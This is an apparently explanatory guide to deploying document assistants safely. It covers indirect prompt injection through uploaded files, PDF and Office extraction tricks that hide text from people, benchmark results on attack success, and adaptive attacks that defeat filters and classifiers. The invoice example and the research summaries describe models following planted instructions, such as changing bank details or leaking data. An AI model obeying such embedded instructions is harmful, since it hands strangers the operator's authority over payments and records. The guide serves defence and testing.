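# Deploying LLM document assistants safely: untrusted uploads, review of tool calls and vulnerability reporting

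## What is a document assistant, and how can a file give it instructions?

A document assistant is an application in which a language model reads files and then answers questions about them, drafts text, or takes actions based on their contents. Organisations use these assistants to summarise contracts, sort job applications and check invoices. The organisation that deploys and configures an assistant for its staff or customers is called the operator, and it makes most of the decisions that determine whether the assistant is safe.

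Text inside a file can steer the model. If the assistant can only answer questions, the worst result is a misleading answer. If it can also send email or change records, whoever wrote the file may be able to trigger some of those actions without logging in.

The running example is an invoice assistant used by a company's accounts department. It has four tools, which let it search files, read a file, change a supplier's bank details and send email. Normally, a clerk asks it to check the week's invoices, and it finds and reads them, then lists the ones that look wrong. When a supplier changes banks, the clerk can ask the assistant to update the record and email a confirmation.

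### From upload to action

An uploaded file is at first only stored. OpenAI's developer documentation, *File inputs*, describes three ways an application can pass a file to a model: upload it and refer to it by an identifier, send its contents with the request, or give its web address.

Before the model receives a PDF or Office file, software called a text extractor turns it into text, and what the model gets depends on the format. From a PDF, OpenAI's software passes on both the text and pictures of the pages, provided the model can take images. From a Word or PowerPoint file, it passes on only the text, without embedded images or charts. For a spreadsheet, it parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. The clerk and the model may therefore be working from different versions of the same document. An extractor can also pick up text that is not visible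 to someone looking at the page.

The application then assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it responds. The prompt includes the operator's standing instructions, usually in a privileged part called the system or developer message. It also includes descriptions of the tools, which OpenAI inserts into the system message, according to its function calling guide. The user's request and the file's text are also included, and they tend to be close together. In OpenAI's sample requests, the file and the question about it are two items in one message with the role label "user".

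The model returns more text. Some of it is an answer for the user, and some may be a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments, such as "read file" with the identifier of one invoice. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the model's prompt. The model then continues, and may produce more tool calls, until it gives a final answer or something else stops it. Unless the developer configures things differently, the model's output determines which tools run and how often.

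Because every tool result goes back into the prompt, a file can get there without being uploaded. The clerk can type a question with nothing attached, and the assistant will fetch a stranger's PDF through the "read file" tool.

When the operator's own code runs a tool, software can also refuse the model's request before the tool runs. Anthropic runs some other tools, such as web search and web fetch, on its own servers, and the operator normally learns of those calls after they finish.

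### Whose instructions count

Four parties influence what the model reads. The vendor makes the model or the product around it. The operator writes the standing instructions and chooses the tools. The user types the request. The file author is whoever wrote the file's content or altered it on the way. Uploading a file doesn't make the user its author, though the two are easy to confuse because the user is often the one who uploads it. For example, a trustworthy clerk can upload an invoice whose content shouldn't be trusted, and the clerk's login is no evidence of who wrote that content.

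Vendors have set out whose instructions their models should follow. In its description of how Claude models should behave, Anthropic gives weight to instructions from three "principals", which are Anthropic itself, operators and users, trusted roughly in that order. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. In Anthropic's example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them and then act on its principals' guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar scheme, the Chain of Command, which assigns a level of authority to each source of instructions, including OpenAI, developers and users.

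Under Anthropic's scheme, a model should treat a line in an invoice asking for bank details to be changed as, at most, evidence that somebody wants the change. That rule seems right, but it describes the behaviour Anthropic wants, and a model can fall short of it.

Prompt injection exploits the shortfall. In the direct form, the person typing to the model tries to override the operator's or vendor's instructions. In the indirect form, someone places instructions in content that the model reads on another person's behalf, and the model follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They noted that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the user, and listed several ways hostile text could reach a model, including web pages retrieved by a search, documents in a collection that an assistant consults,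 and email that an assistant processes.

They then built test applications on GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory, and also tried their ideas on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In one test, an email assistant read a poisoned message, looked through the address book and forwarded the message. In another, the assistant saved the hostile text to its memory and was compromised again when it read that text in a new session after a reset. Bing Chat's filters also let through indirectly delivered text that they would normally have blocked if a user had typed it.

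These demonstrations used models from early 2023 and test applications running on prepared content. They show that this route of attack exists but give little evidence of how often it would work. Greshake and colleagues reported that their injections against a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs.

For an operator, direct and indirect injection differ mainly in who gains access. A clerk who types an improper request to change a supplier's bank details is misusing a power the company gave them, and does so under their own name. An indirect injection gives the same power to someone who has no account and whom the company may never identify.

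### Why there is no enforced boundary

Anyone who has worked on web security will notice that this resembles SQL injection, which has a known fix. In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that the resemblance is superficial and that relying on it is dangerous.

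SQL is the language in which applications put queries to a database. SQL injection is possible when an application pastes whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database can run it as an instruction instead of treating it as data. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the application sends the query with blanks in it and supplies the values separately. The command is fixed before the blanks are filled, so the database engine can only treat their contents as values. This works because the engine handles commands and values differently.

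A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The operator's rules, the clerk's question and the supplier's invoice are all tokens in the same sequence, and any of them can shift the prediction. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV includes hidden text telling the model to approve the application. An operator can put the CV between markers and add a sentence saying that everything between them is data, but the markers and the sentence are also tokens. David C describes current research (detecting injections, training models to prioritise the real instructions, marking out the data) as trying to add a distinction that the technology inherently lacks, and concludes that prompt injection may never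 have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has.

Vendors do label each stretch of a prompt as system, user or tool output, and they train their models to respect the labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers that could recover the label from the model's internal activations. But when a passage's wording suggested one role and its label another, the activations mostly matched the role suggested by the wording. This confusion affected the model's behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

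Models do learn something like a distinction between data and instructions, and they often act on it, so "no distinction" is a little too strong if taken literally. But they don't reliably keep to that distinction regardless of what the text says, and the file's author controls the text.

### The confusable deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with an older class of flaw called the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells the story of a compiler at a commercial computing service. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with that output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had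 permission to write in that directory.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them separate. He considered making the compiler check for forbidden file names but rejected the idea because the billing file was not the only sensitive one, new ones would appear, and some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate. He favoured using capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

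An invoice assistant is in much the same position. It holds the company's authority over supplier records, and it takes in text from people who have none. Hardy's remedy, however, relies on the compiler's program writing statistics at one point and debugging output at another, which let a programmer attach the proper authority to each. A model generates a tool call from the whole prompt at once, so a programmer has no place inside the model to write "this request comes from the invoice, so use the supplier's authority". David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

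An operator should try to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of a prompt injection, and should estimate the impact by considering what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

### An invoice with a request inside

Suppose a company receives an email from the usual address of a supplier it has paid for years. A PDF invoice is attached, for the amount the clerk would expect. The PDF also contains a request, invisible on the page, to change the supplier's bank details to a new account number. Someone may have broken into the supplier's mailbox, or someone who works there may have written the request, and the assistant cannot tell which.

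1. The company's mail system saves the PDF in the folder for incoming invoices.
2. The clerk asks the assistant to check the new invoices and report anything unusual.
3. The model produces a call to "search files". The company's software runs it and returns a list.
4. The model produces a call to "read file" for the supplier's PDF. The text extractor turns the file into text, the hidden sentence along with the rest, and the software returns all of it.
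5. The prompt now holds the operator's instructions, the four tool descriptions, the clerk's request and the invoice. The model may disregard the hidden sentence, or mention it to the clerk as something odd. Or it may produce a call to the tool that changes bank details, with the supplier's name and the new account number as arguments.

At this point the supplier's record is unchanged. The tool call is a few lines of structured text that the company's software has not yet acted on. It would pass most of the software's usual checks because the tool exists, the assistant has permission to use it, the clerk's session is genuine, and the arguments have the right form. OpenAI offers a strict mode that guarantees this form, but a correctly formed account number can still belong to a thief. The call also does not show that the clerk never asked to change the bank details. In OpenAI's format, a call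 contains an identifier, a name and arguments, but no field for which part of the prompt led to it.

The company had two chances to intervene before this point and has one left. The first was at intake, after the email arrived but before the model read the PDF, when the company could have refused the file, converted it or set it aside. The second was to limit the assistant's permissions, since a clerk who only wants invoices checked doesn't need an assistant that can change bank details while reading those invoices. The remaining chance is review, in which a person or a program examines the proposed call before the company's software runs it.

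## Does the model read the same document that a person sees?

The clerk in the invoice example could read every line of the supplier's PDF and find nothing wrong. That is a sensible check on the invoice, but it reveals little about what the assistant will read, because the clerk sees a page drawn by a PDF viewer while the model receives text from a text extractor. The two programs can produce different text from the same file. An extraction divergence is a difference between what a person sees in a file and what the text extractor passes to the model.

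The model may receive content that a person viewing the document can't see, or miss content that is visible to them. Most of these differences are harmless by-products of useful features, such as speaker notes or hidden spreadsheet rows, but an attacker looks for one that changes the model's answer.

### How a PDF can carry two versions of its text

A PDF page is mostly a series of drawing commands, each of which places characters from a font at a given position. The file stores the characters as codes. The viewer uses each code to look up a shape, called a glyph, and paints it without identifying the letter it represents. A text extractor has to identify the letter, and it uses other parts of the file to do so. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes the order in which extractors check those parts. If the font comes with a table that translates its codes into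 letters, the extractor uses the table. If not, it uses the glyph names, and if those are missing too, it treats the code itself as the letter. The PDF standard doesn't require the table to agree with the glyphs. Storing the table separately from the glyphs lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts, and PDFs worked this way long before anyone gave them to language models.

Liu and Ming looked for cases where the page a PDF displays could differ from the text that software extracts from it. They took a machine-readable description of the PDF format, had a language model suggest weak points, and generated 532 groups of test files. In 72 of those groups, different PDF engines extracted different text from the same file. Liu and Ming reduced these cases to 25 distinct divergences in four families.

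- **Semantic overrides** (three divergences): the file declares that a piece of visible text stands for some other text. The page might show the word SAFE while an extractor that follows the declaration returns FRAUD.
- **Invisible text** (eleven): the extractor picks up words that the viewer doesn't visibly paint, for instance because they are transparent, lie beyond the edge of the page or sit underneath something else.
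- **Reading-order splits** (three): every word is visible, but the file stores the words in a different order from the one a reader would follow. A grid that a person reads as A, B, C, D, E, F can come out as A, C, E, B, D, F. On an invoice, that could attach an amount to the wrong line.
- **Font-decoding splits** (eight): the font lacks some of the information that extractors rely on. The page still looks right, but extractors fall back on different guesses about the letters, and some return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters where the page shows plain Latin text.

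The researchers then ran one test file for each divergence through 16 pieces of PDF software. Ten of these can both draw a page and extract its text, so the researchers could compare each program's text with its own picture of the page. All ten showed divergences, from 9 out of 25 in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in the open-source engine PDFium. The other six only produce text for use by other software, and showed between 10 and 20.

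### Stored and displayed content in Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of linked parts, with the content in some parts and the rules for displaying it in others. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) reduces text extraction to three decisions: which parts of the file to read and what to treat as visible (selection), whether to apply the display rules (interpretation), and how to turn a two-dimensional layout into one sequence of text (serialization, or ordering).

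Li's example for interpretation is a budget spreadsheet. The cell for the total stores the number 1,000,000, but its number format shows figures in thousands, a common convention in financial tables, so Excel displays $1,000. An extractor that doesn't apply the format returns 1,000,000. A manager who opens the sheet might approve a budget of $1,000, while an assistant summarising the same file reports a budget of $1,000,000. Li ran such a cell through seven spreadsheet extractors, and all except Apache Tika, a widely used open-source tool, returned the stored number.

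Switching to Tika would not solve the problem, though. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is a study of Office files by a group that included both researchers from the PDF study. It tested eight spreadsheet tools, including Tika, on two other kinds of number format, and all eight returned the stored value. It also describes a mismatch that doesn't involve formatting. A spreadsheet can store a formula alongside its last result. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file and, in the paper's example, shows 57,299. An extractor that can't calculate returns the stored result, which whoever prepared the file had set to 92,874.

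Text extracted from slides can come out in the wrong order, because the file format records where each text box sits but has no rule for which to read first. In Li's test on a simple slide, four of five extractors returned the boxes in an order that no reader would follow. A slide can be arranged so that a person reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" but an extractor returns "Client indemnifies Contractor", which contains exactly the same words.

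To measure selection, Li planted unique strings in the places where an Office file can hold text, ran ten popular open-source extractors, and searched their output for the strings. In 31 of these places, which the paper calls channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. An extractor returned text that the normal view doesn't show in 19 channels, and dropped text that it does show in the other 12.

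Several Word extractors skip headers, footers, footnotes or text boxes. Li gives the example of a pump manual whose footer lists a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. A model that never receives the footer can summarise the rest of the manual accurately but leave out the limit. Similarly, an invoice might have the line "we never change our bank details by email" in its footer, where the clerk can read it but the assistant can't.

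### From the extractor to the answer

An extraction divergence matters to an operator only if it affects the model's answer, and in these studies it usually did. In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services through their official APIs. They sent one-page documents with ordinary requests for a summary or a short answer. The planted text contained false claims and wrong answers but no instructions to the model. Of the 25 divergences, 12 worked against Gemini 3, the fewest for any service, and 21 worked against GPT-5.4, the most.

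They counted a divergence as successful if it worked even once in ten calls, but of the 169 combinations of test document and service that worked at all, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten. When they removed the divergence and left the visible page unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content. The counts describe how many kinds of trick work, not the share of real PDFs that would mislead a service.

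Li built five attacks on Office files and tried each ten times against four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents, which can write and run programs to inspect a file. An attack succeeded if the product adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

| What a person sees | What the extracted text contains | Success across the eight products |
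| --- | --- | --- |
| A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| A report with no security certification | A claim that the company holds one | 65% |
| "authorized" | "unauthorized", because the extractor joins a hidden prefix to the word | 61% |
| A pressure limit in the footer | No pressure limit | 58% |
| "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and every product failed all ten trials of at least one attack. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so the percentages could change with other files.

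Li tested whether more capable models would notice the problem by giving extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 for four of the attacks, excluding the reordered clause. All three gave the false answer in every trial, but answered correctly in every trial when the text came from a clean version of the document. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the million-dollar total against the line items and found that it added up, because the extractor had left the line items unscaled too.

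The route the file took to the model did make a difference. Liu and Ming found that three Claude models of quite different ability let through the same 15 PDF divergences, but GPT-5.4 let through 21 on OpenAI's own API and 17 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In Li's tests, Claude's chat assistant failed 80% of trials and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed 24%. The agents that did best unpacked the file and examined its parts, including the number formats, instead of relying on a standard extraction.

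Knowing which extractor is used isn't enough to know what a model reads, because the version matters too. Liu and colleagues found that one release of the document converter pandoc missed an off-page text box in every test file, while a later release read it in every one. A routine software update can therefore change what a model reads even when the file and the model stay the same. Extracting more kinds of content can also make matters worse, since the two tools that recovered the most kinds also let through the most divergences.

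### Why injection detectors miss many of these files

An injection detector looks for text that reads like an instruction. It would find a number instead in the budget spreadsheet. The reordered clause contains only words that belong in the contract, and the PDF that shows SAFE and yields FRAUD has no instruction either. None of the three files contains hidden text, so a tool that strips out invisible words would leave them unchanged.

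Extraction divergences can also carry instructions, as the supplier's invoice did. These are easier to detect because the instruction itself is suspicious. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) is a benchmark for this case, made up of 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which contain a hidden instruction. Many of the rest are "matched confounders", harmless variants made from the same base documents as the attacks, so that a detector can't score well by recognising a template.

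Meta's PromptGuard, a classifier for prompt injection, caught about a quarter of the attacks when it was given only the extracted text. Extraction had removed the positions, colours and drawing settings that would have shown the text was hidden. A hybrid detector that used both the PDF's structure and its text missed 2 of 973 attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. The published figures imply that nearly all of those false alarms were matched confounders, about 8% of which were flagged.

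These results have serious limitations, most of which Thienpreecha and Subramanian state themselves. The files are synthetic and one page long, and nobody tried to adapt the attacks to evade the detector. A simpler text-only model got a perfect score, but the researchers discounted it after finding that it relied on traces left by their own generator. When they excluded whole families of attack from training, the hybrid detector did badly on some of them. For instructions hidden as acrostics, it rated the attack as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

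An earlier detector, *PhantomLint* (2025) by Toby Murray, found the hidden prompts in all 26 of its synthetic PDF and web-page test documents. This is a good result, but the test set was small and every file in it contained a hidden prompt.

### Reading the page as a picture

The most direct remedy is to turn each page into an image and have a vision model or optical character recognition (OCR) read it. The image excludes text that the viewer doesn't draw and false declarations about what the glyphs mean. Liu and Ming saw results consistent with this approach in Gemini's web chat, where none of the 25 divergences worked on one-page files, although 12 had worked through the API.

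They then added harmless filler pages and kept the attack on the last page. At 40 and 80 pages, every attack still failed in the web chat. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 divergences worked. The service had apparently gone back to extracting text for long documents, with no notice to the user in the interface. The researchers suspect the reason was cost, which seems likely, but they couldn't confirm it from outside.

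Processing time and cost are constraints at scale. Rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per academic PDF on their machine, and Li puts text extraction at roughly a hundredth of the price of having a vision model read the pages. These constraints can matter much less to a single operator. A company that receives 200 invoices a week would need a little over an hour of computer time at 20 seconds each, and invoices are usually shorter than academic papers. That seems worthwhile for documents that lead to payments.

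Images give this protection only if they replace the extracted text. OpenAI's PDF route sends the model both, yet GPT-5.4 let through more divergences than any other model in the main comparison. Sending both can still help when the model compares them. In Li's test of Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, all the models began with extracted text. Grok 4.6, the only one that resisted all five attacks, also examined the rendered document. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered from the text alone and failed every trial.

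Rendering does not protect against an instruction printed in plain view, and it discards things that users may want, such as speaker notes.

### Filters, scanners and Prism

A hidden-text filter drops text during extraction that it classifies as invisible to a person. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with such filters, and found that it removed three of the eleven kinds of invisible text. Kimi's file service suppressed most hidden paragraphs that stood on their own, but often missed a few hidden characters attached to visible text. For example, a reader would see the code LARK-27, but the model would report LARK-27XQ9. This could corrupt short strings such as account numbers and invoice references.

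A static scanner examines the file before extraction and flags structures that could cause a divergence, regardless of what the text says. Liu and Ming's scanner took under 0.3 seconds per academic PDF. It flagged all 25 of their own test files, but they had written its rules for those 25 divergences. Across about 9,700 ordinary PDFs from the web and from academic conferences, warnings about overrides or invisible text appeared in fewer than 1 file in 200. Warnings about font decoding appeared in nearly 7% of the academic papers, and all 30 that the researchers checked by hand were false alarms. The scanner is useful for choosing which PDFs need a closer look, but it is too crude to block files by itself.

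Office files are harder to scan in this way because the suspicious structures are common. In a sample of public documents, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, footers in 56% of Word files and value-changing number formats in 7% of spreadsheets. Rates also vary between collections. Li found hidden sheets in 6% of a set of spreadsheets taken mostly from government sources, while Liu and colleagues found them in under 2% of a different public collection. An operator thinking of flagging hidden sheets should first check how common they are in its own files.

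Li's remedy, a program called Prism, tries to rebuild what a person would see. It applies the display rules in the Office file, which removes hidden text, keeps the referenced footer, and changes the budget total to 1,000. This takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, a popular extractor. When the file alone can't settle a question of layout, Prism draws the document with two different programs, has a vision model read both pictures, and flags any place where they disagree. That step takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it.

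The three models Li tested answered correctly in every trial of the five attacks when Prism's text replaced the ordinary extracted text. Li then made 28 more attack documents. The models gave the false answer in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 with Prism. Prism can also run alongside an existing extractor and report differences. In that mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, and several of those flags identified real but innocent differences.

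Prism is the most promising of the remedies for Office files, but the evidence so far comes from its inventor, and the 28 extra documents use the same mechanisms as the original attacks. The fast part of Prism doesn't yet handle the content of presentations or the text in spreadsheet charts. In a separate test, Prism let through text half a point high, which is too small to read. It also leaves visible instructions in place, because it is designed to reproduce the visible document.

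### A marker-file test for an operator's own pipeline

Most operators cannot see inside a vendor's extraction software, but they can test it by submitting a harmless file whose visible page differs from its underlying text in a known way and checking which version comes back.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex two algebra quizzes that looked identical on the page. One had a sixth problem in its text layer that didn't appear on the printed sheet. Both assistants solved it and remarked that it wasn't part of the visible quiz. Neither added a sixth problem when given the control version. Howard ran each condition only once per assistant, so the test can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that the hidden text reached both models.

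An operator can run a more thorough version in an afternoon:

1. **Collect the files.** Liu and Ming have published their PDF test set, so there is no need to construct one. For Office files, the ordinary menus are enough. Put a different nonsense word in a footer, a footnote, a text box, a slide's speaker notes and a hidden sheet, and add a spreadsheet that displays its figures in thousands. The markers should be plain facts or words, never instructions.
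2. **Make two controls for each file.** One has the same visible page without the marker, to show that the model isn't inventing it. The other has the marker in ordinary visible text, to show that the assistant would report it if it received it.
3. **Use the real route.** If clerks rely on a web page and the invoices arrive through a mail folder, test both. Turn off any tool that can send or change something, and use a test account.
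4. **Look at the extracted text if possible.** An operator that runs its own extractor can search the output for the markers. Otherwise, ask a question that staff would ask, such as "What is the total?", and then ask for the document's text word for word. A marker missing from an answer is weak evidence, because the model may have received it and left it out.
5. **Repeat with a long file.** Add enough blank or filler pages to take one PDF well past 100, with the marker at the end.
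6. **Save the results and run the test again** after any change of model, vendor, extractor version or settings. Liu and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of files in this way to detect changes that a vendor hasn't announced.

If a hidden marker appears in the answer, someone outside the company can give the model text that staff won't see. If a visible marker is missing, staff may be relying on a warning or condition that the model never receives. In either case, the operator may need to use a different extractor or give the model images instead of text, and should consider the result when deciding which file types to accept. A clean result covers only the kinds of mismatch in the test set.

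Attackers can run the same test on any service open to the public. Liu and Ming needed only a four-page PDF to tell all 16 of their PDF programs apart, so an operator shouldn't count on keeping its choice of extractor secret.

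## Can current models and filters be relied on to ignore instructions in a file?

If the hidden request in the supplier's invoice reaches the model, a well-trained model may ignore it. If current models did so nearly every time, an operator could skip most other precautions. There is good evidence that they do. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The figure comes from the model's system card, the safety report that a vendor publishes with a new model. An outside test commissioned by Anthropic had similarly strong results.

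### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each against the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An attack succeeded if it led to an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results with and without an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks a proposed tool call in place of a person.

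| Model | Success without a reviewer | Success with a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 attempts for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost all of the attacks without the reviewer's help. Across three models, attacks succeeded in about 2 of 2,160 attempts (0.09%), which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, successes fell from about 137 to 42 with OpenAI's reviewer switched on. The overall rate doesn't show whether those 42 came from 42 scenarios that worked once each or from five that worked nearly every time, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

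Anthropic paid for the test and published it, although Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand. The attacks were tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and it isn't clear which way this biases the comparison. Anthropic may have fixed that model's weaknesses in its successors, or attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises similar caution in comparing models because the automated attacker in its tests had trained against Claude.

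The test covered coding and browser work, with browser tools that Trajectory Labs supplied, so it provides little direct evidence about invoices. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the 5.83% figure. Willison (2026) reported in August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 with the reviewer on. Rehberger claimed the attack worked 80% of the time.

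### What zero successes in 720 attempts shows

A test with no successes puts an upper limit on the true success rate, but can't show that the rate is zero. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%.

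But a model that ignores an attack once will probably ignore it again, so ten runs of one scenario are not independent. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the limit is about 4%, ten times higher.

Older results suggest that repeated attempts are not independent. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others.

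The right limit for the Trajectory Labs result is therefore between 0.4% and 4%, and 4% is the safer figure for planning. Both figures apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test. By the same arithmetic, an operator would need to test about 300 different scenarios without a single successful attack to support a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. Running 30 scenarios ten times each would not be enough.

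### One model, different settings

Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios, partly because of safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also gives attack success rates with those safeguards off. The table lists these rates alongside results from Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

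| Model | Browser test, safeguards off | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 5.5% |

Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the four in the browser and the least robust on the benchmark. Mythos 5 did well on the benchmark, but nearly a third of the browser attacks succeeded against it. Operators therefore can't apply a rate from one setting to another or assume that a more capable model will be safer. They should also check whether the vendor's safeguards cover their use of the model. Outside the Claude family, the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 20.0%.

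Tests with email and documents are fewer and less reassuring. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), a study of injections that arrive in fragments, attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 37% of the time in email, 7.4% on the code-hosting site GitHub and never in the messaging service Slack. Judging by the percentages, there were only 27 cases per setting, so the exact values don't mean much, but email was clearly the most vulnerable.

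*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) tested coding agents against attacks delivered in six ways, one of which was PDF attachments. Across all six, the attacks succeeded in 66.5% of 4,176 runs. The models were from earlier in 2026, and the success rate ranged from 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see an attack fail, change it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, shows how much this matters. It examines 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero.

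In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote attack text, tried it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. Most of the 12 defences failed against these attacks more than 90% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a subset of scenarios where they compared the two approaches, the automated attacks succeeded in 69% and the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

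The models in that work are now old, and the attackers were deliberately given plenty of computing power, so its success rates don't carry over to current models. The size of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests of the same defence does carry over, because operators still see defences advertised on the basis of fixed tests.

### What each defence does, and what it misses

A vendor can train a model on examples of injected instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. Nasr and colleagues tested one model trained this way, Meta-SecAlign, and found that 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of their own adaptive attacks. The model had learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, but not new ones.

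They noted that, in earlier work on image classifiers, training had given real robustness only when new attacks were generated during the training itself. OpenAI has since used a similar method. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, it trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for breaking defender models, and used the resulting attacks to improve GPT-5.6. One technique that had worked over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, but this kind of training is a plausible reason why newer models do better. Google DeepMind (2025) also trained Gemini against adaptive attacks, and warned that "no model is completely immune".

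An application can put markers around an untrusted file's text. It can also repeat the user's request after that text, a technique called prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues tested sandwiching and a marking method called Spotlighting. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The successful attacks often presented the harmful action as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these attacks, because the model treats the harmful action as part of that request. In the invoice example, the hidden text might describe changing the bank details as a necessary part of checking the invoice. Markers are easy to add and worth using, but Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that a passage's wording can affect the model more than its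 label does.

**Injection classifiers**, the detectors discussed earlier, ideally run before the main model reads the file. Nasr and colleagues tested four of them and got past three, including PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Their attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, which a stranger sending invoices normally couldn't. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office notes about company policy, so a classifier can't block them without also blocking real notes.

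*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on pairs of web pages, mostly taken from live websites, that were identical except for an injection. When asked to find injections, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14–15% of the clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 only 4–5%. However, the published figures imply that Opus missed more than a fifth of the attacks, while Astra missed about 4%. A small detector that the researchers had trained on similar pages raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than most of the large models. It wrongly flagged 1–7% of clean pages, depending on the format.

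At Astra's rate, a company with 200 invoices a week would have to check about 28 harmless ones by hand. The real number could well be lower, since web pages contain more legitimate instructions than invoices do, such as button labels and help text. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate on its own files before letting a classifier block anything.

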